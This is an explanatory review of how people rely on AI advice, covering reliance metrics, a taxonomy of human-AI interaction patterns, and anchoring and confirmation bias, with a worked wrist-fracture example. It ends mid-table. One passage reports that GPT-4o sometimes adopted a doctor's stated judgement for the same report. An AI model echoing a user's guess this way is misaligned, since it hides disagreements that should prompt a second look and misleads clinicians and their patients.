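# Interaction patterns in AI-assisted decisions and their effect on anchoring and confirmation bias

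## How people decide with advice from an AI system

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system offers an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) gives clinical diagnosis, finance, court decisions and forecasting as examples. The person often has the final say even when the software is more accurate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to accountability, since the law can hold a doctor responsible but not an algorithm, and partly to rules such as the European AI Act, which calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. Whether the advice helps depends on how the person uses it, which may in turn depend on when they see it.

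In the running example, a doctor in an emergency department looks at an X-ray of a patient's wrist, and an AI program analyses the same image and displays either "fracture" or "no fracture". The evidence is the X-ray and what the doctor has learned from examining the patient. The initial judgement is the doctor's answer before seeing the program's answer. The final judgement is the doctor's answer after seeing it, and it decides whether the patient goes home with a cast. Some hospitals might show the program's answer beside the X-ray from the start (AI-first), others only after the doctor has recorded an answer (AI-follow), and several other arrangements exist.

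The wrist example is invented, but experiments have studied similar situations. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays of dogs with a tool that estimated how likely each finding was. The tool averaged the predictions of eight neural networks and used a threshold of 0.6 to turn the average into a yes or a no. A one-word answer omits the estimated likelihood, so 0.61 and 0.99 both come out as "present".

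### Four outcomes, and how to count them

The program's answer is right or wrong, and the doctor takes it or refuses it. That gives four outcomes.

| | The AI's answer is right | The AI's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor takes it** | Correct reliance: the doctor had missed a fracture and now treats it | Overreliance: the doctor had seen the fracture and now sends the patient home |
| **The doctor refuses it** | Underreliance: the doctor still misses the fracture | Correct self-reliance: the doctor treats the fracture anyway |

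The overreliance rate is the share of wrong AI answers that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of right ones that they reject. Researchers differ in which cases they count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found ten that used only the final judgement and ten that also used the initial one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses both, and counts overreliance only when a person changes a right initial judgement after wrong advice. If a doctor overlooks a hairline fracture and the program then overlooks it too, a count based on final judgements alone includes the case as overreliance, although the advice did not change the doctor's judgement. The stricter count excludes it, because nobody can infer reliance when the initial judgement already matches the advice.

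Two further measures ignore who was right. The agreement rate is the share of final judgements that match the AI's answer. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. If people never abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed, a short formula connects the two:

agreement rate = match rate + (1 − match rate) × switch rate

The match rate is the share of cases in which a person's initial judgement is the same as the AI's answer. Suppose Dr A has a match rate of 80% and never switches to the program's answer, while Dr B has a match rate of 50% and switches in 60% of the remaining cases. Both have an agreement rate of 80%, but the program changed none of Dr A's answers and 30% of Dr B's.

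A similar gap appears in real data. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to predict which university students would drop out, with a simulated AI as adviser. Final judgements matched the AI's answer 73% of the time, but participants who had first recorded their own answer switched in only 35% of cases where the AI disagreed with them. As Spillner and colleagues point out, a person who often agrees with the AI may have similar intuitions rather than be deferring to it.

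An AI-first study collects no initial judgement, so Dr A and Dr B look the same in its data. Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, a review of 105 articles, count this among the drawbacks of the AI-first pattern. This drawback helps to explain why 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis collected an initial judgement at least some of the time. Researchers using the AI-first pattern can have a second group of doctors read the same X-rays unaided, which gives a match rate for the group but not for any one doctor. They can also have the same doctor read each image twice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did this in part of a large experiment with radiologists, who assessed the same patients with and without AI predictions, at least two weeks apart so that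 their memory of the first reading would fade.

### When the doctor should switch

A switch rate of 35% may be too low, too high or about right, depending on how often the AI is right when its answer differs from the person's.

Suppose that the doctor is right about 70% of X-rays and the program about 85%, and that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more and no less likely. On a yes-or-no question, two different answers mean that exactly one is right. There are two ways for this to happen:

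- The doctor is right and the program wrong: 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105.
- The doctor is wrong and the program right: 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255.

The doctor and the program give different answers in 36% of cases, and the program is right in 71% of those (0.255/0.360). A doctor who knows nothing else about the case should therefore switch to the program's answer. If the program were right only 60% of the time, the doctor alone would be right in 28% of cases and the program alone in 18%. The program would then be right in only 39% of disagreements (0.18/0.46), and the doctor should keep the original answer. The better choice changes at the point where the two are equally accurate.

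A doctor who follows this all-or-nothing rule and always switches to the 85% program is right 85% of the time, the best score available to someone who knows only the averages. That doctor also accepts every wrong answer the program gives, so the overreliance rate is 100%. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to outcome-based scoring for similar reasons. They noticed that teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little. But scoring the same experiments by outcome attributes most of the lost accuracy to people accepting wrong advice.

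Guo and colleagues instead start from the switch rate, the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when the two recommendations differ. They compare it with the switch rate of a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and define overreliance as switching more often than that decision-maker would. They then divide the lost score into a part due to switching too often or too seldom and a part due to switching in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. The distinction is useful in practice because a doctor who switches the right number of times but on the wrong X-rays needs help telling good advice from bad, and trusting the program more would not help with that. Overreliance in the everyday sense, accepting wrong advice, is still worth counting, but the count measures outcomes, and even a person following a sensible policy will accept some wrong advice.

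How do people do in practice? Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks that ranged from skin cancer to fake news. Person and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The AI was right in 21% of all cases and wrong in 13%, so it won roughly three disagreements in five. People took the right advice only 34% of the time and refused the wrong advice 80% of the time. If the doctor in the running example behaved like that, accuracy would come to

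0.595 + (0.105 × 0.80) + (0.255 × 0.34) = 0.766

where 0.595 is the share of cases in which both are right from the start. The doctor gains almost seven points over working alone and still falls well short of the 85% that plain obedience would bring. To draw level without becoming any more gullible, the doctor would have to take right advice about twice as often, 67% of the time.

Misses and false alarms are rarely equally bad, although the analysis so far treats them that way. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a doctor should treat whenever the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a missed fracture is five times as bad as an unnecessary cast, the doctor should treat at any probability above one in six. Suppose that half of the X-rays show a fracture, and that the doctor and the program are each as accurate on broken wrists as on intact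 ones. When the 60% accurate program displays "fracture" and the more accurate doctor disagrees, the chance of a fracture is 39%, so the doctor should still apply the cast.

### Shared errors and varying confidence

Assuming that the doctor and the program make errors independently is convenient but usually wrong, because both look at the same image and a faint crack is hard for both to see. Suppose the doctor is still right in 70% of cases and the program in 85%, but both are right in 65% of cases instead of the 59.5% expected under independence. Their answers now differ in only 25% of cases, and the program is right in 80% of those (0.20/0.25). If anything, this strengthens the case for switching to the program's answer when the two differ. But agreement becomes less reliable, because matching answers are right 87% of the time instead of 93%.

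A doctor who treats an AI's matching answer as an independent second opinion will be too confident if both relied on some of the same information. Economists call this correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a physician who does not realise that an AI recommendation already incorporates key test results and so counts them twice. Extra information never hurts, on average, someone who combines it perfectly, but in their model it can hurt a person with correlation neglect. Such a person makes worse decisions with a weak AI than with no AI when a moderate part of the AI's information overlaps with their own.

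The other simplification is the flat 70%. No doctor is equally sure of every X-ray. On a plainly displaced bone the doctor may be right 95% of the time, and on a possible hairline crack 55%. If the program is right 85% of the time on both sorts, the earlier calculation gives very different results:

| Type of X-ray | Doctor right | Program right when the two differ | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
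| Clear | 95% | 23% | Keep the initial judgement |
| Hard | 55% | 82% | Switch |

With three clear X-rays to every five hard ones, the doctor's average accuracy is still 70%. But a doctor who keeps the initial judgement on the clear ones and follows the program on the hard ones reaches 89%, better than either alone. This is the main reason to want people to use advice selectively rather than obey it. Selective use only works if the doctor's confidence is a fair guide to their accuracy, and the program's confidence matters too. Steyvers and Kumar report that people rely on the AI more when it shows high confidence and their own is low.

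Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays in an experiment first circulated in 2023. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet access to its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The AI's help improved readings when the radiologists were uncertain and made readings worse when they were confident. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves.

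Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found a related oddity among 377 US residents who judged from photographs whether people were over 21. Participants stated a probability, saw "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21" from an AI assistant, and then stated a probability again. In the running example, the doctor's confidence should fall by 18 points in a clear case and 37 points in a hard one when the program disagrees. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, participants did the reverse. Those who had been nearly certain moved furthest when the assistant contradicted them, and those in the middle moved less, whether or not they had information about the assistant's accuracy. A large move doesn't always change the answer, since someone who goes from 5% to 30% is still below 50%.

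### The argument about timing

If people combine advice with their own view this poorly, a different order of events might help. A common argument for this is that AI-first display causes anchoring, the excessive pull of an answer seen early, while AI-follow display avoids anchoring but invites confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that favours the view one already holds. According to the same argument, more dynamic patterns, in which the person asks for help, discusses the case or adjusts the AI's output, reduce both biases.

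This argument draws mostly on Gomez and colleagues, who word it more carefully. They write that AI-first can make people susceptible to anchoring, since people can easily follow or dismiss the AI's answer without much thought when they see it before forming their own. For AI-follow, they rely on Fogliato and colleagues, whose participants rarely revised a provisional diagnosis when the AI's differed, and they say only that this "hints at" confirmation bias. Their caution is justified, because keeping a diagnosis can also be sensible. A doctor who is right 70% of the time has good reason never to switch to the answer of a program that is right 60% of the time.

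The third part goes further than the review by Gomez and colleagues. They suggest that anchoring can be avoided if the AI gives supporting information instead of a verdict, but they warn that help on request may introduce anchoring or confirmation bias, especially when people ask for explanations to check a decision. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) makes a similar argument. It links AI-first designs to anchoring and credits human-first designs with reducing overreliance on wrong advice. It presents what the computer scientist Tim Miller calls evaluative AI, which is built around the person's hypotheses rather than a recommendation, as an alternative to both.

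## Seven ways of dividing a decision between person and AI

The argument about timing contrasts AI-first with AI-follow and groups every other arrangement as "more dynamic". *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, the January 2025 review that supplies most of the argument's material, uses finer categories. Gomez and colleagues searched five databases for experiments published from 2013 to June 2023 in which people made decisions with help from an AI on a screen. They excluded studies that only asked people what they thought of the AI or had them predict its answers. They kept 105 articles from 3,770 search results. Some articles tested several arrangements, so the review covers 131 sequences of interaction, sorted into seven patterns, with some sequences that fit none of them.

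### The building blocks

Gomez and colleagues break each sequence into steps, each consisting of an action and its output. They name eight actions and use an "other" category for any others.

| Action | What happens | In the wrist example |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Someone answers the main question from the evidence | The doctor or the program reads the X-ray and arrives at "fracture" |
| Decide | Someone combines the evidence with the help and settles the answer | The doctor orders a cast |
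| Provide | One side answers a secondary question | The program estimates the patient's bone density |
| Display | One side shows material that supports an answer | The program marks the suspected crack or shows a likelihood of 0.61 |
| Request | One side asks the other for an answer or information | The doctor clicks "show answer" |
| Collect | One side gathers information and passes it on | The doctor enters where the wrist hurts |
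| Modify | One side changes what the other has produced | The doctor moves the program's mark to another bone |
| Delegate | One side keeps the case or hands it over | The doctor leaves the X-ray to the program |

A person predicts by making an initial judgement before receiving any help, and decides by making a final judgement afterwards.

### The patterns, one X-ray at a time

AI-first is the most common pattern, with 67 sequences. The doctor sees the X-ray and the AI's answer, "no fracture", together from the start, and only has to decide. In 81% of these sequences, the AI's answer came with extra information, such as an explanation or a confidence value. Other researchers call this pattern the concurrent paradigm or the one-step workflow.

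In AI-follow (28 sequences), the person predicts first, then sees the AI's answer, and then decides. For example, a doctor predicts "fracture", the program displays "no fracture", and the doctor makes the final decision. The AI's answer came with supporting material in 68% of these sequences. AI-follow is also called the sequential paradigm or two-step workflow.

In secondary assistance (16 sequences), the AI gives the doctor relevant information without saying whether the wrist is fractured. For example, it might estimate bone density and leave the doctor to work out what a low value means for this wrist. Eleven of the 16 sequences involved tasks that need expertise, which makes sense because a layperson could do little with a bone density estimate.

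In request-driven assistance (25 sequences), the person has to ask the AI for help. They could request the AI's answer in 14 sequences and supporting information in 13, so at least two sequences offered both. People were free to skip the AI's answer in only three of the 14. In one of those three, participants looking for a house that met certain requirements could search on their own or with an AI system's help.

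Six sequences fall under AI-guided dialogue. For example, the program asks the doctor how the patient fell and where it hurts, then displays "fracture" once it has the information it needs. Five of the six used a conversational interface. In the sixth, people identified birds by deciding on one attribute at a time, with suggestions from the AI, and then checked the category the AI proposed. The dialogue still ends with the AI's answer, and the definition does not require the person to record their own answer first, so this pattern may delay anchoring without removing it.

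In user-guided adjustment (9 sequences), the person gives information to the AI. The doctor notices that the program has the patient's age wrong, corrects it and sees a new result. In five of the articles that Gomez and colleagues cite for this pattern, people could change inputs and see how the AI's output changed, for example by altering a defendant's details to see the effect on a prediction of reoffending. In the other four, people's corrections were used to improve the model later. Retraining may help the next doctor, but it can't reduce bias in the current decision, so only the first five articles are relevant to the claim that adjustment reduces that bias.

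Delegation (9 sequences) gives the decision to either the person or the AI. The doctor may leave an X-ray to the program without seeing its answer. Similarly, participants in one study gave an AI part of their money to invest. The program may instead keep the easy X-rays and send the rest to the doctor. In one system, the person could object to the allocation and take charge.

The remaining group contains sequences that involve several linked decisions, continuous interaction or a third party. It also includes one study that averaged the person's and the AI's independent answers.

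### What the counts can support

The seven counts add up to 160, 29 more than the number of sequences, because a sequence can fit more than one pattern. For example, if the program sends a difficult X-ray to the doctor with its own answer attached, the sequence counts as both delegation and AI-first. The counts describe what researchers built for experiments, and hospitals or banks may use a quite different mix.

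The patterns are also unevenly spread across tasks. The review has 14 AI-first and 4 AI-follow sequences in healthcare, and 21 AI-first and 2 AI-follow sequences for generic tasks such as labelling photographs. Artificial tasks, such as estimating quantities, are the exception, with 7 AI-first and 8 AI-follow sequences. They make up more than a quarter of the AI-follow sequences but only about a tenth of the AI-first ones. A difference between the average AI-first and AI-follow results would therefore partly reflect the difference in tasks, so a fair test has to use both patterns on the same cases.

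### Hard cases

In AI-first display, as Gomez and colleagues define it, the AI's answer and the evidence appear simultaneously, even though the name suggests that the answer comes first. If a doctor instead reads "fracture" beside the patient's name in a worklist before opening the X-ray, the doctor examines the whole image with an answer already in mind, which makes anchoring most likely. With simultaneous display, the doctor can look at the bones first, although a single word is much quicker to read than an X-ray. Showing the answer before the evidence is better treated as a separate variant, and an experiment on it should not count as a test of ordinary AI-first display.

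Looser definitions blur the distinction. *From Evidence to Decision* defines an AI-first workflow as one that provides the recommendation first and then lets the person accept or reject it, which fits both the worklist and the shared screen. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases AI-first as the AI presenting a prediction before the person makes the final decision. Taken literally, that covers AI-follow too, because the AI's answer still comes before the final decision. The patterns differ in whether the person has given an answer before seeing the AI's. A program that waits ten seconds before displaying "no fracture" is still AI-first, because nobody can check whether the doctor has reached a view by then.

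A verdict and secondary assistance can also be hard to tell apart. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a system that labelled a patient's risk of gestational diabetes as low or high for healthcare professionals who had to predict the condition. They count this as secondary assistance, but a professional could turn "high risk" into an answer with almost no further thought, just as a doctor could with "high risk of fracture". Such a label can presumably anchor people about as strongly as a verdict. Bone density is a safer example of secondary assistance because the doctor still has to answer the question about the fracture.

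#### Does a request button change the pattern?

Ten of the AI-first sequences let people press a button to control when the AI's help appeared. This makes a new pattern only if the person can finish the case without pressing the button. If pressing it is compulsory, the AI's answer is on screen for every decision, and the button adds only a pause in which the person may think. *From Evidence to Decision* lists display on demand as one of four designs for cognitive forcing, and a compulsory button fits that description well. If the answer is already visible and the button reveals only an explanation, the sequence is still AI-first.

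With an optional button, the doctor chooses which cases come with the AI's answer. Suppose a doctor is right on 95% of clear X-rays and 55% of hard ones, and a program is right on 85% of both. If the doctor requests the program's answer only for the hard X-rays and always follows it, accuracy is 85% on the cases with help and 95% on those without. The program has raised accuracy on the hard cases by 30 percentage points, but comparing cases with and without help would make it look harmful. Studies of optional requests therefore need a comparison group that cannot request the answer, or one that always sees it.

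#### A chatbot that hears the guess first

Suppose the doctor types the findings into a chatbot, adds "I think this is only a sprain" and asks whether the chatbot agrees. This session combines AI-follow with a request, because the doctor makes a prediction, then asks for an answer, and will decide after reading it. It isn't AI-guided dialogue, because the doctor is leading. If the doctor and the chatbot then exchange arguments before the doctor decides, the session becomes a dialogic pattern in the broader sense, which doesn't require the AI to lead.

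This still differs from ordinary AI-follow because the doctor's initial judgement has become part of the AI's input. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) describe a "second opinion" role for large language models in which the model may or may not receive the person's view. They tested whether receiving it changes the model's answer, using 100 radiology reports from patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, half of whom had one. They had first removed the straightforward cases, in which the report mentioned an embolism by name. OpenAI's GPT-4o received each report twice, once with a statement that a doctor had judged it positive and once with a statement that a doctor had judged it negative. For six of the 100 reports, the model's answer matched the doctor's stated judgement both times.

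Six in a hundred is a small effect, and it comes from one older model and one set of prompts, with no human participants. Still, it shows that the two kinds of AI-follow can produce different advice from the same evidence. When a model adopts the doctor's guess, the doctor no longer sees a disagreement that should have prompted a second look. The switch rate doesn't capture this because it counts only the disagreements that remain. An experiment with a chatbot should therefore report whether the AI received the initial judgement.

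#### Can people agree on the labels?

Woolley and colleagues applied categories close to Gomez's to the registry records of 15 clinical trials. Two human experts and six language models marked each category as true, false or uncertain for every trial. The consensus put 13 of the 15 trials under AI-first, but on average only 5.3 of the eight classifiers agreed on that category and 4.9 on AI-follow. AI-follow also received more "uncertain" marks than any other category, 47 out of 120.

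These figures probably exaggerate the difficulty. The researchers included trials that they expected to be hard to classify, five of the six models were small, and it is often unclear from registry records when the clinician sees the AI's output. Full papers are more informative, but Gomez and colleagues still found some descriptions too thin to reconstruct the whole interaction and had to interpret them. Two of them split the articles, and one then checked the coding for consistency. Some misclassification would not erase the difference between 67 and 28, but it may erase the difference between 6 and 9.

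### Other ways to draw the map

Radiologists have their own vocabulary. Fujioka, Tsukada and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, describe three uses of AI in reading images:

- As a second reader, the AI contributes only after the radiologist has read the images alone. This corresponds to AI-follow, provided that the radiologist commits to an answer before the results appear.
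- As a concurrent reader, the AI supplies its results while the radiologist is reading, which corresponds to AI-first.
- As a first reader, the AI analyses the images before anyone else, and the radiologist makes the diagnosis from the candidates it has marked.

The terms "first reader" and "AI-first" vary in meaning between papers, so collecting studies by label will mix distinct arrangements. In the European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (2023), "first reader" means that the radiologist checks only the AI's results, a use not yet licensed for clinical work at the time. This is close to delegation, since no person examines the parts of the image that the AI left unmarked. *Detection of cerebral aneurysms using artificial intelligence* (2022) uses the same term whenever the AI's marks are on the scan before the radiologist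 interprets it. That arrangement is AI-first if the radiologist still reads the entire scan. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), "AI-first" means that an AI replaces the first of two readers, after which a radiologist can confirm, dismiss or add marks.

Tsiakas and Murray-Rust (2024), in *Unpacking Human-AI interactions*, take a more abstract approach. They reduce interaction to messages that provide or request something, and specify the type of information in each, such as a prediction or an explanation. Designers can build existing patterns from these messages or combine them into new ones. In the chatbot case, the scheme distinguishes a doctor who types "sprain" into the chat, which provides the AI with a prediction, from one who writes it on a study form, which sends the AI nothing. The eight actions in the Gomez taxonomy record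 that the doctor made a prediction but not where it went.

Van Berkel, Skov and Kjeldskov (2021), in *Human-AI Interaction*, classify by timing instead. In Tsiakas and Murray-Rust's summary, intermittent interaction proceeds in turns, with the system responding to an explicit cue from the user. In continuous interaction, the system responds to an ongoing stream of input, and the user can accept or ignore each response. In proactive interaction, the AI acts first, when some predefined change occurs. An ultrasound program that marks suspicious areas while the doctor moves the probe is continuous. The doctor's view and the AI's marks develop together, so it is hard to say what would count as an initial judgement. Gomez and colleagues put continuous cases in their leftover category and observe that most research has studied turn-taking.

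Some classifications don't consider order. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) sorts 51 studies by purpose, such as resource coordination or training. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design space with six elements: the sociotechnical context, assumptions about how people should decide, the people involved, the AI's capabilities, the interaction, and evaluation. The Gomez patterns cover only one aspect of one element, so we shouldn't expect too much from timing. For example, two hospitals could both use AI-follow and get different results because one has experienced radiologists and the other has junior doctors on night shifts.

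### What the corpus leaves out

The search by Gomez and colleagues ended about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so it largely predates research on decisions with large language models. Chappidi and colleagues reviewed 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 and identified 17 roles that researchers had assigned to such models. Several of these roles do not clearly fit any of the seven patterns. In one, the model argues against a decision that the person has already recorded. In another, the model is instructed to support the person's reasoning without giving an answer. In a third, the model voices a minority view in a group. Forty-eight of the papers combined at least two roles. These numbers are not comparable with the earlier counts, because the 113 papers include systems that researchers designed for human review but never tried on users.

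Drafting is another gap. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025 and distinguished assistance, allocation of tasks, and "propose-and-verify", in which the AI produces something that a person checks, corrects and signs. All 11 studies of administrative work in the review used propose-and-verify, with outputs such as clinical notes and billing codes. In terms of building blocks, this is AI-first followed by modification. But a clinician can accept most of a drafted note and rewrite two sentences, so measures that assume one answer per case, such as the switch rate, don't apply directly.

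Gomez and colleagues also excluded robots, because a physical body adds dimensions to an interaction, and games, because they are more complex and less constrained. They kept decision tasks that merely had game elements. The exclusions make the remaining studies easier to compare, but they probably remove many settings where person and AI respond to each other from moment to moment. For example, a surgeon working with a robotic arm can rarely stop to record an initial judgement.

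Interactive patterns were hard to generalise about even in the older literature. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), a modelling paper, grouped conference papers from 2018 to 2021 by the kind of assistance they studied, three "static" and one interactive. It modelled only the static kinds because there were few papers on interaction and each had its own design.

### The biases that the review links to each pattern

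In their discussion, Gomez and colleagues add several costs to the biases already mentioned, on grounds of varying strength.

| Pattern | Bias or cost they mention | What they base it on |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | Anchoring, overreliance, a weaker sense of being in control | Reasoning for anchoring, an earlier study for overreliance |
| AI-follow | Possible confirmation bias, the effort of reopening a case | The veterinary radiology experiment |
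| Secondary | No anchoring, but the help may not meet users' needs | Reasoning |
| Request-driven | Confirmation bias or anchoring, especially when people seek explanations to verify a decision | A qualitative paper on explanation displays in healthcare |
| Dialogue, adjustment, delegation | None | |

They compare the effort of reopening a case to that of recovering from an interruption, since the person has to return to a task that seemed finished. This effort may also explain why people keep their answers under AI-follow. A doctor who keeps "fracture" after seeing the AI's answer, "no fracture", may be favouring evidence for the first answer, or may not want to read the X-ray again.

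Gomez and colleagues did not measure any of these links in their review. They recorded the task, the AI system and the order of actions in each article, but did not extract any measure of anchoring or confirmation bias. They focused on the common patterns because biases are easier to identify with more studies. The row for dialogue, adjustment and delegation is therefore empty because there is too little research on these patterns, and it is not evidence that they reduce bias.

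## Anchoring: when following AI advice is a bias

Gomez and colleagues link AI-first display to anchoring by reasoning alone, so the link still needs evidence, and what counts as evidence depends on what anchoring is. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

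The two wheel numbers are 55 apart and the two estimates are 20 apart, so each extra point on the wheel raised the typical estimate by about 0.36 points. The wheel gives no information about the United Nations, so the increase should have been zero and the whole effect is bias.

An anchor can also be informative. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result, which was sensible, but they extrapolated too little. An AI's answer is usually more like the partial product than the number from the wheel, so it should have some influence. That influence is a bias only if it is stronger than the information warrants.

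### Why anchors pull

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move away from it until they reach a plausible value, and stop there. Suppose a doctor would find any likelihood of fracture between 30% and 60% plausible. The doctor would settle on 60% if the AI displayed 90%, but on 30% if it displayed 10%.

The main rival account is selective accessibility, which the psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in the 1990s. When people consider whether the anchor could be the true value, they think of evidence that fits it, and this evidence still comes to mind most easily when they make an estimate. For example, a doctor who has just read "fracture" looks for a crack and notices irregularities in the bone, while one who has read "no fracture" notices the smooth edges.

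The evidence for insufficient adjustment is mixed. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* reports that anchors affect people told to disregard them, and even people who saw them too briefly to notice. Neither result fits well with a deliberate process of adjustment. But *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* (Teovanović, 2019) found that among more reflective participants, the more intelligent ones were less susceptible, as expected if moving away from an anchor takes mental effort. Sleepiness should make that effort harder, yet *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found no stronger anchoring in people woken during the night. Anchoring may well involve both insufficient adjustment and a search for details that fit the anchor. Extra time should help with the first, but it may do little for a doctor who spends it finding more details that fit the program's answer.

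Even adjusting too little from an anchor can be reasonable. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, describe a model in which the mind repeatedly proposes a small change to its current estimate and accepts or rejects it. After enough steps, the starting point no longer matters. But each step takes time, so the best policy is often to stop while the estimate is still somewhat too close to the anchor. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested this in two experiments. People adjusted less when time was costly and more when errors were costly, whether they had generated the anchor themselves or been given it. A doctor with forty X-rays waiting might therefore accept some bias toward the anchor in order to get through them all. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much weight the doctor gives to the patient's interests, because the doctor saves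 time at the patient's risk.

### Three reasons for the same answer

Suppose a wrist X-ray shows a faint crack, the program displays "no fracture", and the doctor enters "no fracture" too. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Automation bias: the doctor did not look closely because the program had already answered.
- Anchoring: the doctor looked closely, but started from the program's answer and ended up too near it.
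- Reasoned deference: the doctor saw the crack, knew that the program is usually right on hard X-rays when the two disagree, and chose the answer more likely to be correct.

The agreement rate and the overreliance count are the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Making the doctor examine the image would help with automation bias more than with anchoring, and reasoned deference may need no remedy.

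An experiment can separate anchoring from other reasons for following AI advice by changing one thing at a time. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Participants who also had to correct any figure they flagged as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not. Anchoring cannot easily explain this difference, since both groups saw the suggestions, but the extra work can. People with favourable attitudes towards AI also missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

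### A formula for a biased decision-maker

Beck and colleagues cite an earlier paper for the claim that anchoring on AI advice grows when time is short. In that paper, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, modelled a person who combines evidence with an AI's answer, and then ran two experiments. Applied to the wrist, their model is:

odds of a fracture = (evidence ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ

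The evidence ratio is how many times more likely the X-ray's appearance is if the wrist is broken than if it is intact. The AI ratio is the same comparison for the AI's answer, and the prior odds are the odds of a break before the doctor has seen either. If all three exponents are 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, applied to evidence and advice that are independent given the true answer. Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring as β above 1, which gives too much weight to the AI's answer, and confirmation bias as γ above 1, which gives too much weight to the prior belief.

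Suppose half of all X-rays show a fracture, so the prior odds are 1, and the evidence in this X-ray raises the odds of a fracture to 4. The program displays "no fracture". If the program is right 70% of the time, the AI ratio is 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. If it is right 85% of the time, the ratio is 0.15/0.85, or 0.18.

| Program's accuracy | β | Resulting chance of a fracture | Doctor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
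| 70% | 1 (no bias) | 63% | Fracture |
| 70% | 2 (anchoring) | 42% | No fracture |
| 85% | 1 (no bias) | 41% | No fracture |

A doctor who gives twice the proper weight to a program that is 70% accurate behaves almost exactly like one who gives the proper weight to a program that is 85% accurate. We can tell them apart only if we know how accurate each doctor had reason to think the program was.

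Rastogi and colleagues used their participants' agreement rate instead of estimating β, reasoning that agreement rises as β rises. It does, but it also rises when the person's own reading matches the AI's answer and when the person has good reason to trust the AI. A high agreement rate is a sign of anchoring only if it exceeds the rate an unbiased person would reach, which they did not calculate.

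### Two experiments with student grades

In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts, such as past failures, absences and their parents' education. They practised on 15 cases, seeing the correct answer and the AI's prediction after each one. To induce anchoring, the researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases on which it performed that well. Its real accuracy on new cases was 66.5%. Participants then judged 36 more cases with the AI's prediction on screen. In eight of these, the researchers flipped a correct prediction, which lowered the accuracy of the displayed predictions to 58.3%.

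Each participant had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, in four blocks of nine cases with the times in random order. On the flipped cases, participants rejected 48% of the AI's predictions when given 10 seconds and 67% when given 25. The rejection rate rose by an estimated one percentage point or so per extra second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. On the other cases, participants rejected about one prediction in ten, whatever the time limit.

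Rastogi and colleagues interpret this as people adjusting further from the anchor when they have more time. But someone who has taken in only half of the ten facts has weaker evidence, and should rely more on an adviser with a reputation for 85% accuracy. So an unbiased person would also reject more flipped predictions when given more time. The experiment had no group working without the AI under the same four time limits, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from reading the case properly.

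The second experiment, with 479 people, did include a group without AI. The researchers trained a weaker AI on seven of the ten facts, so participants had information that it lacked. They again described the AI as 85% accurate, although it was right on only 60% of the 40 test cases. The AI had low confidence on half of these cases. The researchers aimed to give people more time on those, where their own knowledge should be most useful, and less time on the cases where the AI had high confidence.

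| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
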